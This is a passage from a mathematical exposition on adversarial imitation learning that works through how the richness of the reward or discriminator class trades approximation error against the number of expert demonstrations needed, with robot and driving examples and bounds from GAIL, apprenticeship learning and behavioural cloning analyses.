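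Zhang and colleagues point out that a large discriminator is still useful, because the distance over a small class can be tiny while the distributions are very different by other measures. For bounded ReLU neurons on such an input space, the IPM goes to zero exactly when the Wasserstein distance does, but the ratio between the IPM and a close relative of the Wasserstein distance is unbounded. An IPM of zero would mean that the distributions match, but trained learners never reach zero.

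A small nonzero distance can guarantee very little when the compatible coefficient is large. Let $x$ be a car's position across a road in metres, and let the class contain single ReLU neurons in $x$, with slope at most 1, and their negatives. The true reward is 0 up to a lane edge, rises linearly to 1 over the next centimetre, and stays at 1. Its slope changes by 100 at each end of this ramp. A single neuron's slope changes only once, by at most 1, so any combination of neurons that equals the reward has a total absolute weight of at least 200. Two neurons with weights 100 and $-100$ achieve this, so the coefficient is exactly 200. An IPM of 0.01 then guarantees only that expert and learner differ by at most 2 per step in true reward, which is already certain because the reward lies between 0 and 1. If the class contained the ramp itself, the same IPM would guarantee a difference of at most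 0.01.

### Rewards outside the span

Suppose now that $r^*$ is not in the span, but that some function $f$ in the span satisfies $|r^*(s,a)-f(s,a)|\le e$ for every state-action pair. Split the true reward into $f$ and the remainder $r^*-f$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r^*] = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f]\Big) + \mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r^*-f] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r^*-f].$$

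The bracket is at most $\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal{R}}$ times the IPM, by the argument above. Each of the other two terms contributes at most $e$. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives

$$V_{r^*}(\pi_E) - V_{r^*}(\pi) \le \frac{\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal{R}}\; d_{\mathcal{R}}(\rho_{\pi_E},\rho_\pi) + 2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The coefficient is now that of $f$, since $r^*$ has none. The term $2e/(1-\gamma)$ remains even if the learner matches the expert perfectly on every reward in the class, and more demonstrations do not reduce it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, it is already 2.

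The bound holds for every $f$ in the span, so we can use whichever $f$ gives the smallest value, which is not always the one closest to $r^*$. Suppose $r^* = r_1 + 0.01g$, where $r_1$ is a candidate and $g$ is a function with values between $-1$ and $1$ whose coefficient is 100. Taking $f = r^*$ leaves no error and has a coefficient of up to 2. Taking $f = r_1$ leaves an error of 0.01 and has a coefficient of at most 1. If the IPM is 0.05, the difference per step is at most 0.10 with $f = r^*$ and 0.07 with $f = r_1$, so ignoring $g$ gives the better guarantee. If the IPM is 0.01, the limits are 0.02 and 0.03, so including $g$ gives the better one. This trade-off also qualifies the result of Zhang and colleagues. A span that approximates every continuous function allows $e$ to be as small as we like, but the coefficient of $f$ may grow without limit as $e$ shrinks.

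Bounding the error by its largest value over all states is often too pessimistic. A reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at a lane edge is at least 0.5 away from any continuous function somewhere near the edge, so $2e$ is at least 1 and the bound is useless. But the derivation needs only the average of $|r^*-f|$ under the expert plus its average under the learner. If $f$ is a steep ramp that is wrong only within a centimetre of the edge, the error adds little to either average as long as neither policy spends much time there. The expert's average is fixed, but the learner's depends on where it drives, and matching the expert on a weak class may not prevent it from driving along the edge.

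The class of constants is again the extreme case. The best $f$ is the constant halfway between the lowest and highest values of $r^*$, with coefficient 0 and an error of half the range. The bound is then the range of $r^*$ divided by $1-\gamma$, which holds for any two policies even without expert demonstrations.

### A robot that breaks things

A robot carries objects to a goal. The expert and the learner both reach the goal in 95% of episodes, but the expert breaks an object in 2% of episodes and the learner in 40%. We treat each episode as a single step with $\gamma = 0$ to avoid discounting. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal minus 1 for a breakage, so the expert earns $0.95-0.02 = 0.93$ on average and the learner earns $0.95-0.40 = 0.55$, a value gap of 0.38.

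If the only candidate is the goal reward (with its negative), the IPM is $|0.95-0.95| = 0$, and training stops because the adversary has no reward under which the learner does worse than the expert. Adding a candidate that is 1 for a breakage and 0 otherwise, again with its negative, raises the IPM to $0.40-0.02 = 0.38$. The true reward is now in the span, with a weight of 1 on the goal and $-1$ on breakages, so its coefficient is $|1|+|-1| = 2$ and the bound is $2 \times 0.38 = 0.76$.

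The table shows the best bound for each class. Every class contains the one above it and the negatives of its own functions. For the last row, we assume that breakages are independent of reaching the goal.

| Candidate rewards | IPM | Coefficient of $f$ | Error $e$ | Bound on the value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constants only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Also: goal | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Also: breakage | 0.38 | 2 | 0 | 0.76 |
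| Also: goal minus breakage | 0.38 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| All functions of the two outcomes with values in $[-1,1]$ | 0.76 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

The bounds in the first two rows are correct, but they come entirely from the error term. A designer who looked only at the IPM of 0 would conclude that the learner had succeeded.

With the breakage reward in the class, further training can reduce the IPM. If the IPM falls to 0.05, the value gap is at most 0.10. A learner that reaches the goal in 90% of episodes and breaks something in 7% has a gap of exactly 0.10, so the coefficient of 2 can't be any smaller in this example.

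Often the designer can add only a proxy. Suppose the robot has a noise sensor whose reading is always within 0.1 of the breakage reward, and the class contains the goal and the sensor reading. Then $e = 0.1$, and a perfect match still allows a gap of 0.2. The gap reaches 0.2 if the expert breaks objects in 2% of episodes and works where the sensor reads 0.1 too high, while the learner breaks objects in 22% of episodes and works where the sensor reads 0.1 too low. Both then have an average reading of 0.12.

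If the recorded states and actions contain no information about breakages, a discriminator with only those inputs cannot detect breakages, however large its network is. The designer has to add an input that contains this information.

### The case against small linear classes

Ho and Ermon motivate GAIL with an argument of this kind against apprenticeship learning, the family of earlier methods with linear rewards. They argue that linear classes are often too restrictive to produce expert-like behaviour unless the designer chooses the features very carefully. They write that if the true reward is not in the class, a learner can do at least as well as the expert on every reward in the class and still not behave like the expert.

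They also explain the failure by noting that apprenticeship learning is equivalent to finding a reward in the class that explains the demonstrations and then running reinforcement learning on it. The policy therefore gets information about the expert only through that reward. In the robot example, a class with only the goal feature can convey only "reach the goal", so a policy gets no extra reward for being careful.

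Ho and Ermon require the learner's policy to equal the expert's, which is stricter than requiring a small value gap. A class can contain the true reward and still not meet this standard. In the earlier two-lane example, the learner matches the expert on every reward that ignores lanes, even though their policies differ. Ho and Ermon's condition on the class is also stricter than necessary, because it is enough for the span to contain the true reward. This makes little difference for linear classes, whose span adds only rescaled rewards and constants, so the objection still holds for the linear classes it was aimed at. It is weaker against small non-linear classes such as single neurons, where the problem is a large coefficient rather than a missing reward.

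Chen and colleagues make a similar point about long-run average reward. They say that if the class contains all 1-Lipschitz functions, two policies a small distance apart are nearly the same almost everywhere. With a kernel class or a class of fairly simple networks, the distance can be small even when the policies are not very close. They conclude that recovering the expert's policy requires a sufficiently diverse class.

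The second half of the remark is right, as the robot example shows. The first half needs qualifying, because two policies can be close in Wasserstein distance but far apart in return. A learner that always drives 10 centimetres to the side of the expert is at a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. If the true reward is 1 within 5 centimetres of the expert's line and 0 elsewhere, the learner earns no reward. The compatible coefficient covers the rewards between these extremes. A reward that changes by at most $K$ units per metre is $K$ times a 1-Lipschitz function, so its coefficient is at most $K$, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to $K$.

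An unrestricted class removes the need for any such assumption. Xu and colleagues prove that if the Jensen–Shannon divergence remaining under GAIL's ideal discriminator is small, the value gap is small for every reward with a known range. In Ho and Ermon's convention, the bound is the range of the reward times $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}}/(1-\gamma)$. For the car that swerves into the ditch, the divergence of 0.46 gives a bound of about 6.8, compared with an actual gap of 4.74. Because of the square root, halving the bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

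### Functions that the true reward does not use

Making the class richer eventually stops helping. In the last two rows of the robot table, adding all the other functions of the two outcomes leaves the coefficient at 1 and doubles the bound. If every candidate takes values in $[-1,1]$, the coefficient is at least half the range of $r^*$, because a combination with total weight $W$ has a range of at most $2W$. Once a class reaches that minimum, more candidates of the same scale can't lower the coefficient, but they can raise the IPM.

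A designer who knew which functions were useless would leave them out. A rich class is valuable to the extent that the designer is unsure which reward in its span is the true one, because one match gives a guarantee for all of them at once, each with its own coefficient.

When the task is well understood, a weak class can be the better choice. If the robot's owner cares only about the goal and breakages, two features are enough, and it does not matter whether the learner moves its arm like the expert. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that if an unknown test reward lies in the class, the min-max objective controls the performance gap directly, and the learner need not reproduce the expert's whole distribution of trajectories. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that an earlier method with linear classes trained large neural network policies in environments with hundreds of observation dimensions,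 but they limit its use to settings where such classes describe the expert's behaviour well.

A designer can easily underestimate how much they have to know for this. The person who wrote down only the goal feature presumably also thought they understood the task well. A forgotten feature does not show up in the IPM over the class, so a designer with a small class needs another check, such as watching the learner.

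### The expert's faults and the expert's environment

The guarantee covers only the learner's performance relative to the expert's. The proof does not assume that the expert's policy is optimal, so the result applies widely, including to human demonstrators, who are rarely optimal. But a perfect match also copies the expert's mistakes. If the expert broke objects in 40% of episodes, a perfect match on any class that contains the breakage reward would require the learner to break them in 40% as well.

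A symmetric class even penalises improvement. Suppose a learner beats the expert on both counts, reaching the goal in 97% of episodes and breaking objects in 1%. Its IPM over the goal and breakage rewards is still 0.02, and further training would push it back towards the expert. A designer who knows that the goal is good and breakages are bad can drop the negated rewards and the absolute value, which leaves the adversary only "more goals" and "fewer breakages". The expert's advantage on these is $-0.02$ and $-0.01$, so the learner provably does better under every reward that combines them with positive weights. The smaller class gives a stronger result here because the designer has used knowledge that the demonstrations lack.

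The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the learner matched the expert. Both occupancy measures depend on the environment's transition probabilities, so changing those can affect the two measures differently. Suppose the expert carries objects past the right side of a table and the learner goes past the left, but they match on the goal and on breakages, each breaking something in 2% of episodes. If someone then puts a vase on the left side, the learner may break it while the expert is unaffected. A richer class that included rewards for the route would have prevented this failure. But even an exact match of occupancy measures determines the learner's behaviour only in states that the expert visits, and a new environment can lead the learner to others.

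A match can "transfer" in two senses. The theorems here cover transfer from the candidate rewards to the true reward in a fixed environment. Transfer to a new environment is a separate problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour make the same distinction, and treat recovering the reward as a goal in its own right when the learned reward is meant for use in a new environment. There the learner would train again on the recovered reward under the new transition probabilities, and a small IPM in the old environment does not show that this reward is the right one to train on.

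## What a richer class costs in demonstrations

Training reduces the mismatch between the learner and the sampled expert demonstrations, but the guarantees for the true reward require a small mismatch with the expert's underlying distribution. The richer the reward class, the more these two mismatches can differ.

### From the empirical match to the population match

Let $\hat\rho_E$ be the distribution that gives equal weight to each of $n$ demonstrated state-action pairs. The average of a reward over the demonstrations usually misses its true average under $\rho_{\pi_E}$ by a little. The largest miss over the whole class is the uniform deviation:

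$$U_n(\mathcal{R}) = \sup_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\rho_{\pi_E}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho_E}[r]\Big| = d_{\mathcal{R}}(\rho_{\pi_E},\hat\rho_E).$$

This is itself an IPM, the distance between the expert and the expert's own recordings. The learner can run its policy as often as it likes, so for now we treat its occupancy measure as known. By the triangle inequality, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

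$$d_{\mathcal{R}}(\rho_{\pi_E},\rho_{\hat\pi}) \le U_n(\mathcal{R}) + d_{\mathcal{R}}(\hat\rho_E,\rho_{\hat\pi}).$$

Suppose training stops within $\hat\epsilon$ of the smallest empirical match that any policy in $\Pi$ can reach. If $\Pi$ is realisable, one of those policies is the expert's, and its empirical match is exactly $U_n(\mathcal{R})$. The learner's empirical match is therefore at most $U_n(\mathcal{R})+\hat\epsilon$, which gives

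$$d_{\mathcal{R}}(\rho_{\pi_E},\rho_{\hat\pi}) \le 2\,U_n(\mathcal{R}) + \hat\epsilon.$$

The factor of 2 allows for two errors. The demonstrations can make the expert's policy look worse than it is by $U_n$ and the learner's policy look better than it is by the same amount. If $\Pi$ does not contain the expert's policy, the smallest population match within $\Pi$ is added to the bound.

The number of policies in $\Pi$ does not appear in this bound, because $U_n$ depends only on the expert's data and the reward class. For behavioural cloning, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the value gap that involves no reward class but grows with the logarithm of the number of policies. Their bound assumes deterministic policies and a finite $\Pi$ that contains the expert's policy.

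### Why a larger class deviates more

A reward that is $+1$ on half of the expert's visits and $-1$ on the other half has a true average of 0, but its sampled average over 100 independent pairs is typically off by about 0.08. With 1,000 such rewards, statistically independent of each other, each is still typically off by about 0.08, but the furthest off is wrong by about 0.34. The adversary chooses its reward after seeing the demonstrations, so it can choose that one, and the learner then has to correct a difference that does not exist in the expert's behaviour.

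For a finite class, Hoeffding's inequality shows how fast this effect grows. If a reward takes values in $[-1,1]$, the probability that its sampled average misses by more than $t$ is at most $2e^{-nt^2/2}$. For $N$ rewards, the probability that at least one misses by more than $t$ is at most $N$ times that. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

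$$U_n(\mathcal{R}) \le \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2N/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With 1,000 independent pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 0.086 for one reward, 0.146 for a thousand and 0.187 for a million, so having a million times as many candidate rewards roughly doubles the limit.

An infinite class needs one of the two capacity measures defined earlier. One can cover the class to accuracy $\varepsilon$, apply the finite bound to the cover, and add $2\varepsilon$ to account for functions outside it. Or one can use Rademacher complexity, because the expected uniform deviation is at most twice the expected complexity. The proof replaces the expert's true distribution with a second, imaginary sample of the same size. Swapping the $i$-th pairs of the two samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so one may flip the sign of each difference at random, which turns the deviation into a correlation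 with random signs.

### Demonstrations are sequences

Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent pairs, but consecutive steps of a demonstration are usually very similar. Chen and colleagues prove a bound that allows for this. They use the long-run average reward in place of the discounted return, and they assume that the expert's state-action pairs form a stationary Markov chain that forgets its past exponentially fast. In their notation $\beta(k)$ measures how much the past can change the probabilities of events at least $k$ steps later, and they require

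$$\beta(k) \le \beta_0\, e^{-\beta_1 k^{\alpha}}$$

for some positive constants $\beta_0$, $\beta_1$ and $\alpha$. This is called exponential $\beta$-mixing.

Given $m$ demonstrations of length $T$ and rewards with absolute value at most $B$, their theorem takes this form (slightly condensed), with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$d_{\mathcal{R}}(\rho_{\pi_E},\rho_{\hat\pi}) - \inf_{\pi} d_{\mathcal{R}}(\rho_{\pi_E},\rho_{\pi}) \le O\!\left(B\sqrt{\frac{\log\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{R},\,1/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}})+\log(1/\delta)}{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}}\right)+\hat\epsilon,$$

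$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{mT}{\zeta},\qquad \zeta = \Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta_1}\log\tfrac{\beta_0 T}{\delta}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The result has the same form as in the finite case, with the covering number in place of $N$. The accuracy of the cover is $1/\sqrt{n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$, so the cover becomes finer as the data increase. The number $\zeta$ is roughly the number of steps after which the chain's state barely depends on where it was, and $n_{\mathrm{eff}}$ takes the place of the number of independent pairs.

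To prove this, Chen and colleagues cut each demonstration into blocks of length on the order of $\zeta$ and separate the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. The even block between two successive odd blocks is long enough to make the later one nearly independent of the earlier one, so the proof can treat the odd blocks as independent with a small added probability of failure. The same argument applies to the even blocks.

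The correction can be large. Suppose $\beta_0 = 1$, $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, so the dependence falls by a factor of $e$ every ten steps. With $T = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\zeta$ is about 99. Ten demonstrations contain 10,000 pairs, but they count as about 100 independent pairs in the theorem.

Apart from the slow growth of $\zeta$, only the product $mT$ matters, so one very long demonstration is as good as many short ones. This depends entirely on the mixing assumption. An expert who assembles a product and then stops does not return to the early states, and a demonstration that starts from a fixed position is not stationary. For such tasks and for discounted returns, the safe sample size is the number of demonstrations. Taking step $t$ of each demonstration with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ gives one independent pair per demonstration from the discounted occupancy measure.

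### The estimation term of Xu, Li and Yu

Xu and colleagues assume independent pairs from the start and use Rademacher complexity. With $n$ pairs from the expert, $n$ from the learner and rewards between $-B$ and $B$, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the population match is at most the smallest empirical match within $\Pi$, plus $\hat\epsilon$, plus

$$\mathrm{Estm} = 2\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_{\pi_E}(\mathcal{R}) + 2\,\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_{\hat\pi}(\mathcal{R}) + 12B\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

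The reward class's complexity appears twice in the sum, once for the expert's sample and once for the learner's. More interaction with the environment can reduce the learner's term, but only more demonstrations can reduce the expert's. To bound the value gap, Xu and colleagues multiply the whole sum by the compatible coefficient and divide by $1-\gamma$. A larger class can lower the coefficient but can only raise the complexity terms.

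They call the smallest mismatch between a policy in $\Pi$ and the demonstrations the approximation error of the policy class. The name is misleading, because this quantity is usually above zero even when $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. The expert's policy does not exactly match a finite sample of its behaviour, and the mismatch grows as the reward class gets richer. So the reward class affects this part of the bound as well as the estimation term.

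The constants are also so large that the theorem is not much use for choosing a number of demonstrations. With $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 1000$, the last part of the estimation term is 0.73 however rich the class is, and the largest possible IPM is only 2. The theorem is more useful for comparing how the error grows for different classes.

### Growth across classes

The table gives the order of the uniform deviation for $n$ independent pairs. The last column gives the number of pairs needed for a deviation of 0.1. It omits constants and the allowance for $\delta$, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful.

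| Reward class | Order of the deviation | Example | Pairs for 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N$ functions with values in $[-1,1]$ | $\sqrt{\log N/n}$ | $N = 10^6$ | 1,400 |
| Linear in $q$ features with values in $[-1,1]$, weight vector of length at most 1 | $\sqrt{q/n}$ | $q = 100$ | 10,000 |
| The same features, absolute weights adding up to at most 1 | $\sqrt{\log q/n}$ | $q = 100$ | 460 |
| Unit ball for a kernel with values up to 1 | $\sqrt{1/n}$ | Any dimension | 100 |
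| 1-Lipschitz functions on a $d$-dimensional cube, $d \ge 3$ | $n^{-1/d}$ | $d = 10$ | $10^{10}$ |
| All functions with values in $[-1,1]$ on $S$ state-action pairs | $\sqrt{S/n}$ | $S = 10^6$ | $10^8$ |

The kernel class has the smallest deviation in the table, even though it can contain functions of unlimited variety. Its norm limit allows sharply varying rewards only at a tiny scale, where they cannot pick up much noise. The drawback is that a true reward that varies sharply has a very large compatible coefficient, if it has one at all.

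For linear rewards on $q$ features, Chen and colleagues get a bound that grows with $\sqrt{q}$. They also assume a limit on the length of the feature vector that does not depend on $q$. The deviation is then at most the limit on the weights times the length of the error in the average feature vector, which is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ for independent samples regardless of $q$. The $\sqrt{q}$ in their corollary therefore seems to come from the covering argument rather than from the reward class. If instead each feature can be as large as 1, as in the table, the feature vector can have length $\sqrt{q}$, and the deviation can grow with $\sqrt{q}$.

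The Lipschitz class needs the most demonstrations for robot tasks. Sun and colleagues quote the rate $n^{-1/d}$ for its Rademacher complexity, where $d$ is the covering dimension, meaning that covering the input space takes at most about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$. (In one dimension the correct rate is $n^{-1/2}$.) At the $n^{-1/d}$ rate, halving the deviation takes 8 times as much data in three dimensions and about a million times as much in twenty.

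The class cannot do better because it contains the 1-Lipschitz reward equal to minus the distance from a state-action pair to the nearest demonstrated pair. This reward averages 0 over the demonstrations, but over the expert's true distribution it averages minus the expert's typical distance from the nearest demonstration, so the expert appears to do worse than its own demonstrations. If the expert's pairs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional unit cube, with distance measured by the largest coordinate difference, the typical distance is at least about 0.24 for a thousand demonstrated pairs and at least about 0.12 for a million.

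Sun and colleagues note that the covering dimension can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. Camera images of a robot arm have thousands of pixels, but if only three joints move, the images may lie on a three-dimensional surface. The number of demonstrations needed then depends on the dimension of that surface, provided the distance between images reflects the distance between joint positions.

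Chen and colleagues' theorem gives no useful bound for this class beyond one dimension. The logarithm of the covering number at accuracy $\varepsilon$ is roughly $\varepsilon^{-d}$, which is $n^{d/2}$ at their accuracy of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their bound is then of order $n^{d/4-1/2}$, which stays constant in two dimensions and grows with the data in three. A coarser cover gives $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, the rate implied by Sun and colleagues' sample-size result for Lipschitz rewards. Using covers at many accuracies gives $n^{-1/d}$. All these bounds describe the same class and the same data, so a poor bound can be due to the proof as much as to the class.

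Neural networks are harder to place in the table. For networks with $D$ layers of width $w$ and spectral norms of at most 1, Chen and colleagues bound the deviation by about $\sqrt{w^2D/n_{\mathrm{eff}}}$, up to a logarithmic factor, where $w^2D$ is roughly the number of weights. With three layers of width 1,024, the bound falls below 1 only when there are more than three million effectively independent pairs.

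Xu and colleagues replace the number of weights with a complexity measure based on weight norms, but their formula divides that measure by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$. This can't be right in general, because any class that contains the zero function and one reward of ordinary size has a Rademacher complexity of order at least $1/\sqrt{n}$. The formula probably omits the norm of the whole data set, which grows with $\sqrt{n}$. With that factor restored, the network term shrinks at the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate and is much larger than the formula gives.

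### The shape of the weight limit

The two linear rows of the table use the same features and differ only in the limit on the weights. This difference separates two early apprenticeship-learning algorithms, one by Abbeel and Ng and the other by Syed and Schapire. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, list the number of demonstrations each needs for a value gap of at most $\epsilon$ when there are $k$ features:

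$$\text{Abbeel and Ng: } O\!\left(\frac{k\log k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\right),\qquad \text{Syed and Schapire: } O\!\left(\frac{\log k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\right).$$

With $k = 100$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 5$, these come to about 184,000 and 1,800 demonstrations, ignoring constants. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this $\epsilon$ is 5% of the largest possible return.

Abbeel and Ng limit the Euclidean length of the weight vector to 1, so the deviation is the length of the vector of sampling errors. With 100 features whose averages are each off by 0.01, that length is 0.1. Syed and Schapire use non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the deviation is the largest single error, which in this example is 0.01. The largest error rises slowly as features are added, which produces the logarithm.

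This saving depends on the true reward. Suppose the true reward gives each of the $k$ features the weight $1/\sqrt{k}$. The weight vector has length 1, so the reward belongs to Abbeel and Ng's class. Its weights add up to $\sqrt{k}$, so its compatible coefficient for Syed and Schapire's class can be as large as $\sqrt{k}$. Multiplying their deviation of $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ by $\sqrt{k}$ gives $\sqrt{k\log k/n}$, and the saving disappears. The saving remains when the reward depends mainly on a few features and the designer doesn't know which. The designer must also know the sign of each feature's weight or add the negative of every feature to the list, which only replaces $\log k$ with $\log 2k$.

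The same comparison lists a sample size for GAIL that does not depend on the discriminator class. That sample size can't hold for every class, because the error bound listed beside it includes the Rademacher complexity of the discriminator class.

### Unlimited capacity

Sun and colleagues prove that comparing samples can be useless when the adversary can choose any bounded function. They study a learner that sees the expert's observations but not its actions. In their example, the learner takes a single action from a fixed starting state. The expert's action leads to an observation drawn uniformly from one half of a large set $\mathcal{X}$, and the only other action leads to one drawn uniformly from the other half. The policy class contains the expert's policy and a policy $\pi'$ that always takes the wrong action.

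We now collect $M$ observations each from the expert, a perfect imitator that uses the expert's policy, and a learner that uses $\pi'$. If $M$ grows no faster than $\log|\mathcal{X}|$, the probability that the expert's sample shares no observation with either learner's sample tends to 1 as $\mathcal{X}$ grows. When there is no overlap, the adversary can choose a reward of $+1$ on every observation in the expert's sample and $-1$ on everything else. The empirical distance is then 2, the largest possible value, for both learners. This is correct for $\pi'$, whose observations always come from the wrong half, but the correct distance for the perfect imitator is 0.

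Suppose the expert's half contains a million equally likely observations, and the expert and the perfect imitator each provide 100. There are 10,000 ways to pair an expert observation with an imitator observation, and each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is 0.01. In about 99% of cases, the two samples have no observations in common and look as different as possible, even though the imitator is perfect.

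The problem is worse than the logarithm in the theorem suggests. Coincidences are rare when $M$ is well below 1,000, the square root of the number of possible observations. A few coincidences do not help much, because the adversary can still separate all the other observations. Reducing the uniform deviation to 0.1 takes about 64 million sampled observations, or 64 for each possible one.

The data in this example are enough to distinguish the two policies with a smaller class. If the class contained only the reward that is 1 on the expert's half and 0 on the other, along with its negative, the empirical distance would be 0 for the perfect imitator and 1 for $\pi'$, even with one observation each. The larger class also contains this reward, but the maximum includes rewards that memorise the sample, which make both policies look equally bad. Sun and colleagues conclude that the designer should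 explicitly limit the discriminator's capacity. Their theorem is about this way of comparing two samples, and other estimators can avoid the problem.

### Choosing the size of the class

As the reward class grows, the error in approximating the true reward falls and the uniform deviation rises. We can calculate both in a one-dimensional example. The state is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and the true reward is a 1-Lipschitz function of $x$. The reward class consists of all functions with values in $[-1,1]$ that are constant on each of $k$ equal cells. We assume $n$ independent samples, a realisable policy class and perfect optimisation. We measure the gap per step, without the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

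Within a cell of width $1/k$, the true reward varies by at most $1/k$, so the constant halfway between its lowest and highest values is off by at most $1/(2k)$. As before, this error counts twice, which adds $1/k$ to the bound.

For the deviation, the adversary chooses $+1$ or $-1$ on each cell according to the sign of the sampling error there. If $p_j$ is the expert's true frequency in cell $j$ and $\hat p_j$ the sampled one, the deviation is $\sum_j|\hat p_j - p_j|$. The expected size of each error is at most $\sqrt{p_j/n}$, and the sum of these is largest when all cells are equally likely, at $\sqrt{k/n}$. The triangle inequality doubles it. The piecewise-constant approximation, shifted by a constant, belongs to the class, so its compatible coefficient is at most 1. Altogether, the expected gap is at most

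$$\frac{1}{k} + 2\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

| Number of cells $k$ | Bound for $n = 1000$ | Bound for $n = 8000$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.23 |

With two cells, almost all of the bound is approximation error, so eight times the data barely lowers it. With 100 cells, almost all of it is estimation error. The bound is lowest at $k = n^{1/3}$, where it equals $3n^{-1/3}$. The best number of cells therefore grows with the data, from 10 for 1,000 samples to 20 for 8,000, and halving this minimum takes eight times as many samples. By the same calculation, the best class in $d$ dimensions divides each axis into about $n^{1/(d+2)}$ parts, and the bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/(d+2)}$.

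These figures are upper bounds, not predictions of the learner's error. The best $k$ also depends on how tightly the bound is calculated. The approximation has a range of at most 1, so its coefficient is at most one half. Using this tighter coefficient halves the estimation error, moves the best choice for 1,000 samples from 10 cells to about 16, and lowers the bound from 0.30 to 0.19.

The actual gap can be far smaller still. Suppose that with 100 cells and 1,000 samples, the learner exactly matches the sampled frequency of every cell. Its average reward under the piecewise-constant approximation of the true reward then equals the sampled average. The approximation doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so the sampled average has a standard error of at most 0.016. Adding 0.01 for differences within cells gives about 0.026, compared with a bound of 0.64. The bound is much higher because it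 also covers rewards that the adversary picks to fit noise in the sample, and the true reward isn't picked that way.

A learner often can't reproduce the sampled frequencies exactly, because no policy in the environment produces them. The remaining mismatch can add to the gap, and a richer class can make it larger. How close the actual error comes to the bound therefore depends on how closely the learner can fit the sample, and the number of cells alone doesn't determine that fit.

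## Whether the cost in demonstrations is unavoidable

So far, a richer reward class has needed more demonstrations because the learner matches the raw sample, and the adversary can pick whichever reward has the largest sampling error. Demonstrations can be used in other ways. Behavioural cloning, for example, has no reward class, yet its error bounds hold for every bounded reward.

### What cloning depends on

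Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, which chooses the policy

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i\mid s_h^i)}$$

from $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each. They assume that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and $R$ and that the finite policy class $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

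$$V_{r^*}(\pi_E)-V_{r^*}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 policies, 1,000 demonstrations, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.085. With 10,000 demonstrations, it falls to 0.0085, whereas a bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ would fall only by a factor of about three.

The proof first shows that minimising the logarithmic loss selects the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. This holds because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, which are the same for every policy. Standard results on maximum likelihood then bound the squared Hellinger distance between the trajectory distributions of learner and expert, $\sum(\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q})^2$, by $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

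The second step bounds the value gap by $4R$ times this squared distance. Two policies behave identically until they first choose different actions, so the probability that they disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever one is in control. An episode with a disagreement loses at most $R$, however long it is.

The guarantee covers every reward with a total between 0 and $R$, so a large set of possible true rewards doesn't, on its own, mean the learner needs many demonstrations. But the logarithm of the policy class's size can be as large as the capacity of a reward class. If $\Pi$ contains every deterministic policy on a million states with two actions, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 693,000, and the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 55 million demonstrations.

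For a stochastic expert the rate is slower. Up to constants, Foster and colleagues' bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{R\log(n)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's expected return depends on which action it draws. It is 0 for a deterministic expert and never exceeds $R^2$. Foster and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, using problems with three states, two actions, two policies and only two candidate rewards. On at least one of these problems, any given algorithm has a gap of at least a constant times $\sqrt{\sigma^2/n}$ with probability at least one eighth, even if it can query the expert during training. With a stochastic expert, a smaller reward class can therefore reduce the factor in front of the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rate but cannot remove the rate itself.

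These results also assume that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy. If the best policy in $\Pi$ disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, the standard bound for cloning gains a term of order $RH\varepsilon$, which Foster and colleagues describe as tight in general. In a 1,000-step episode, disagreement on one step in a thousand makes that term as large as $R$.

### Rewards that separate the available policies

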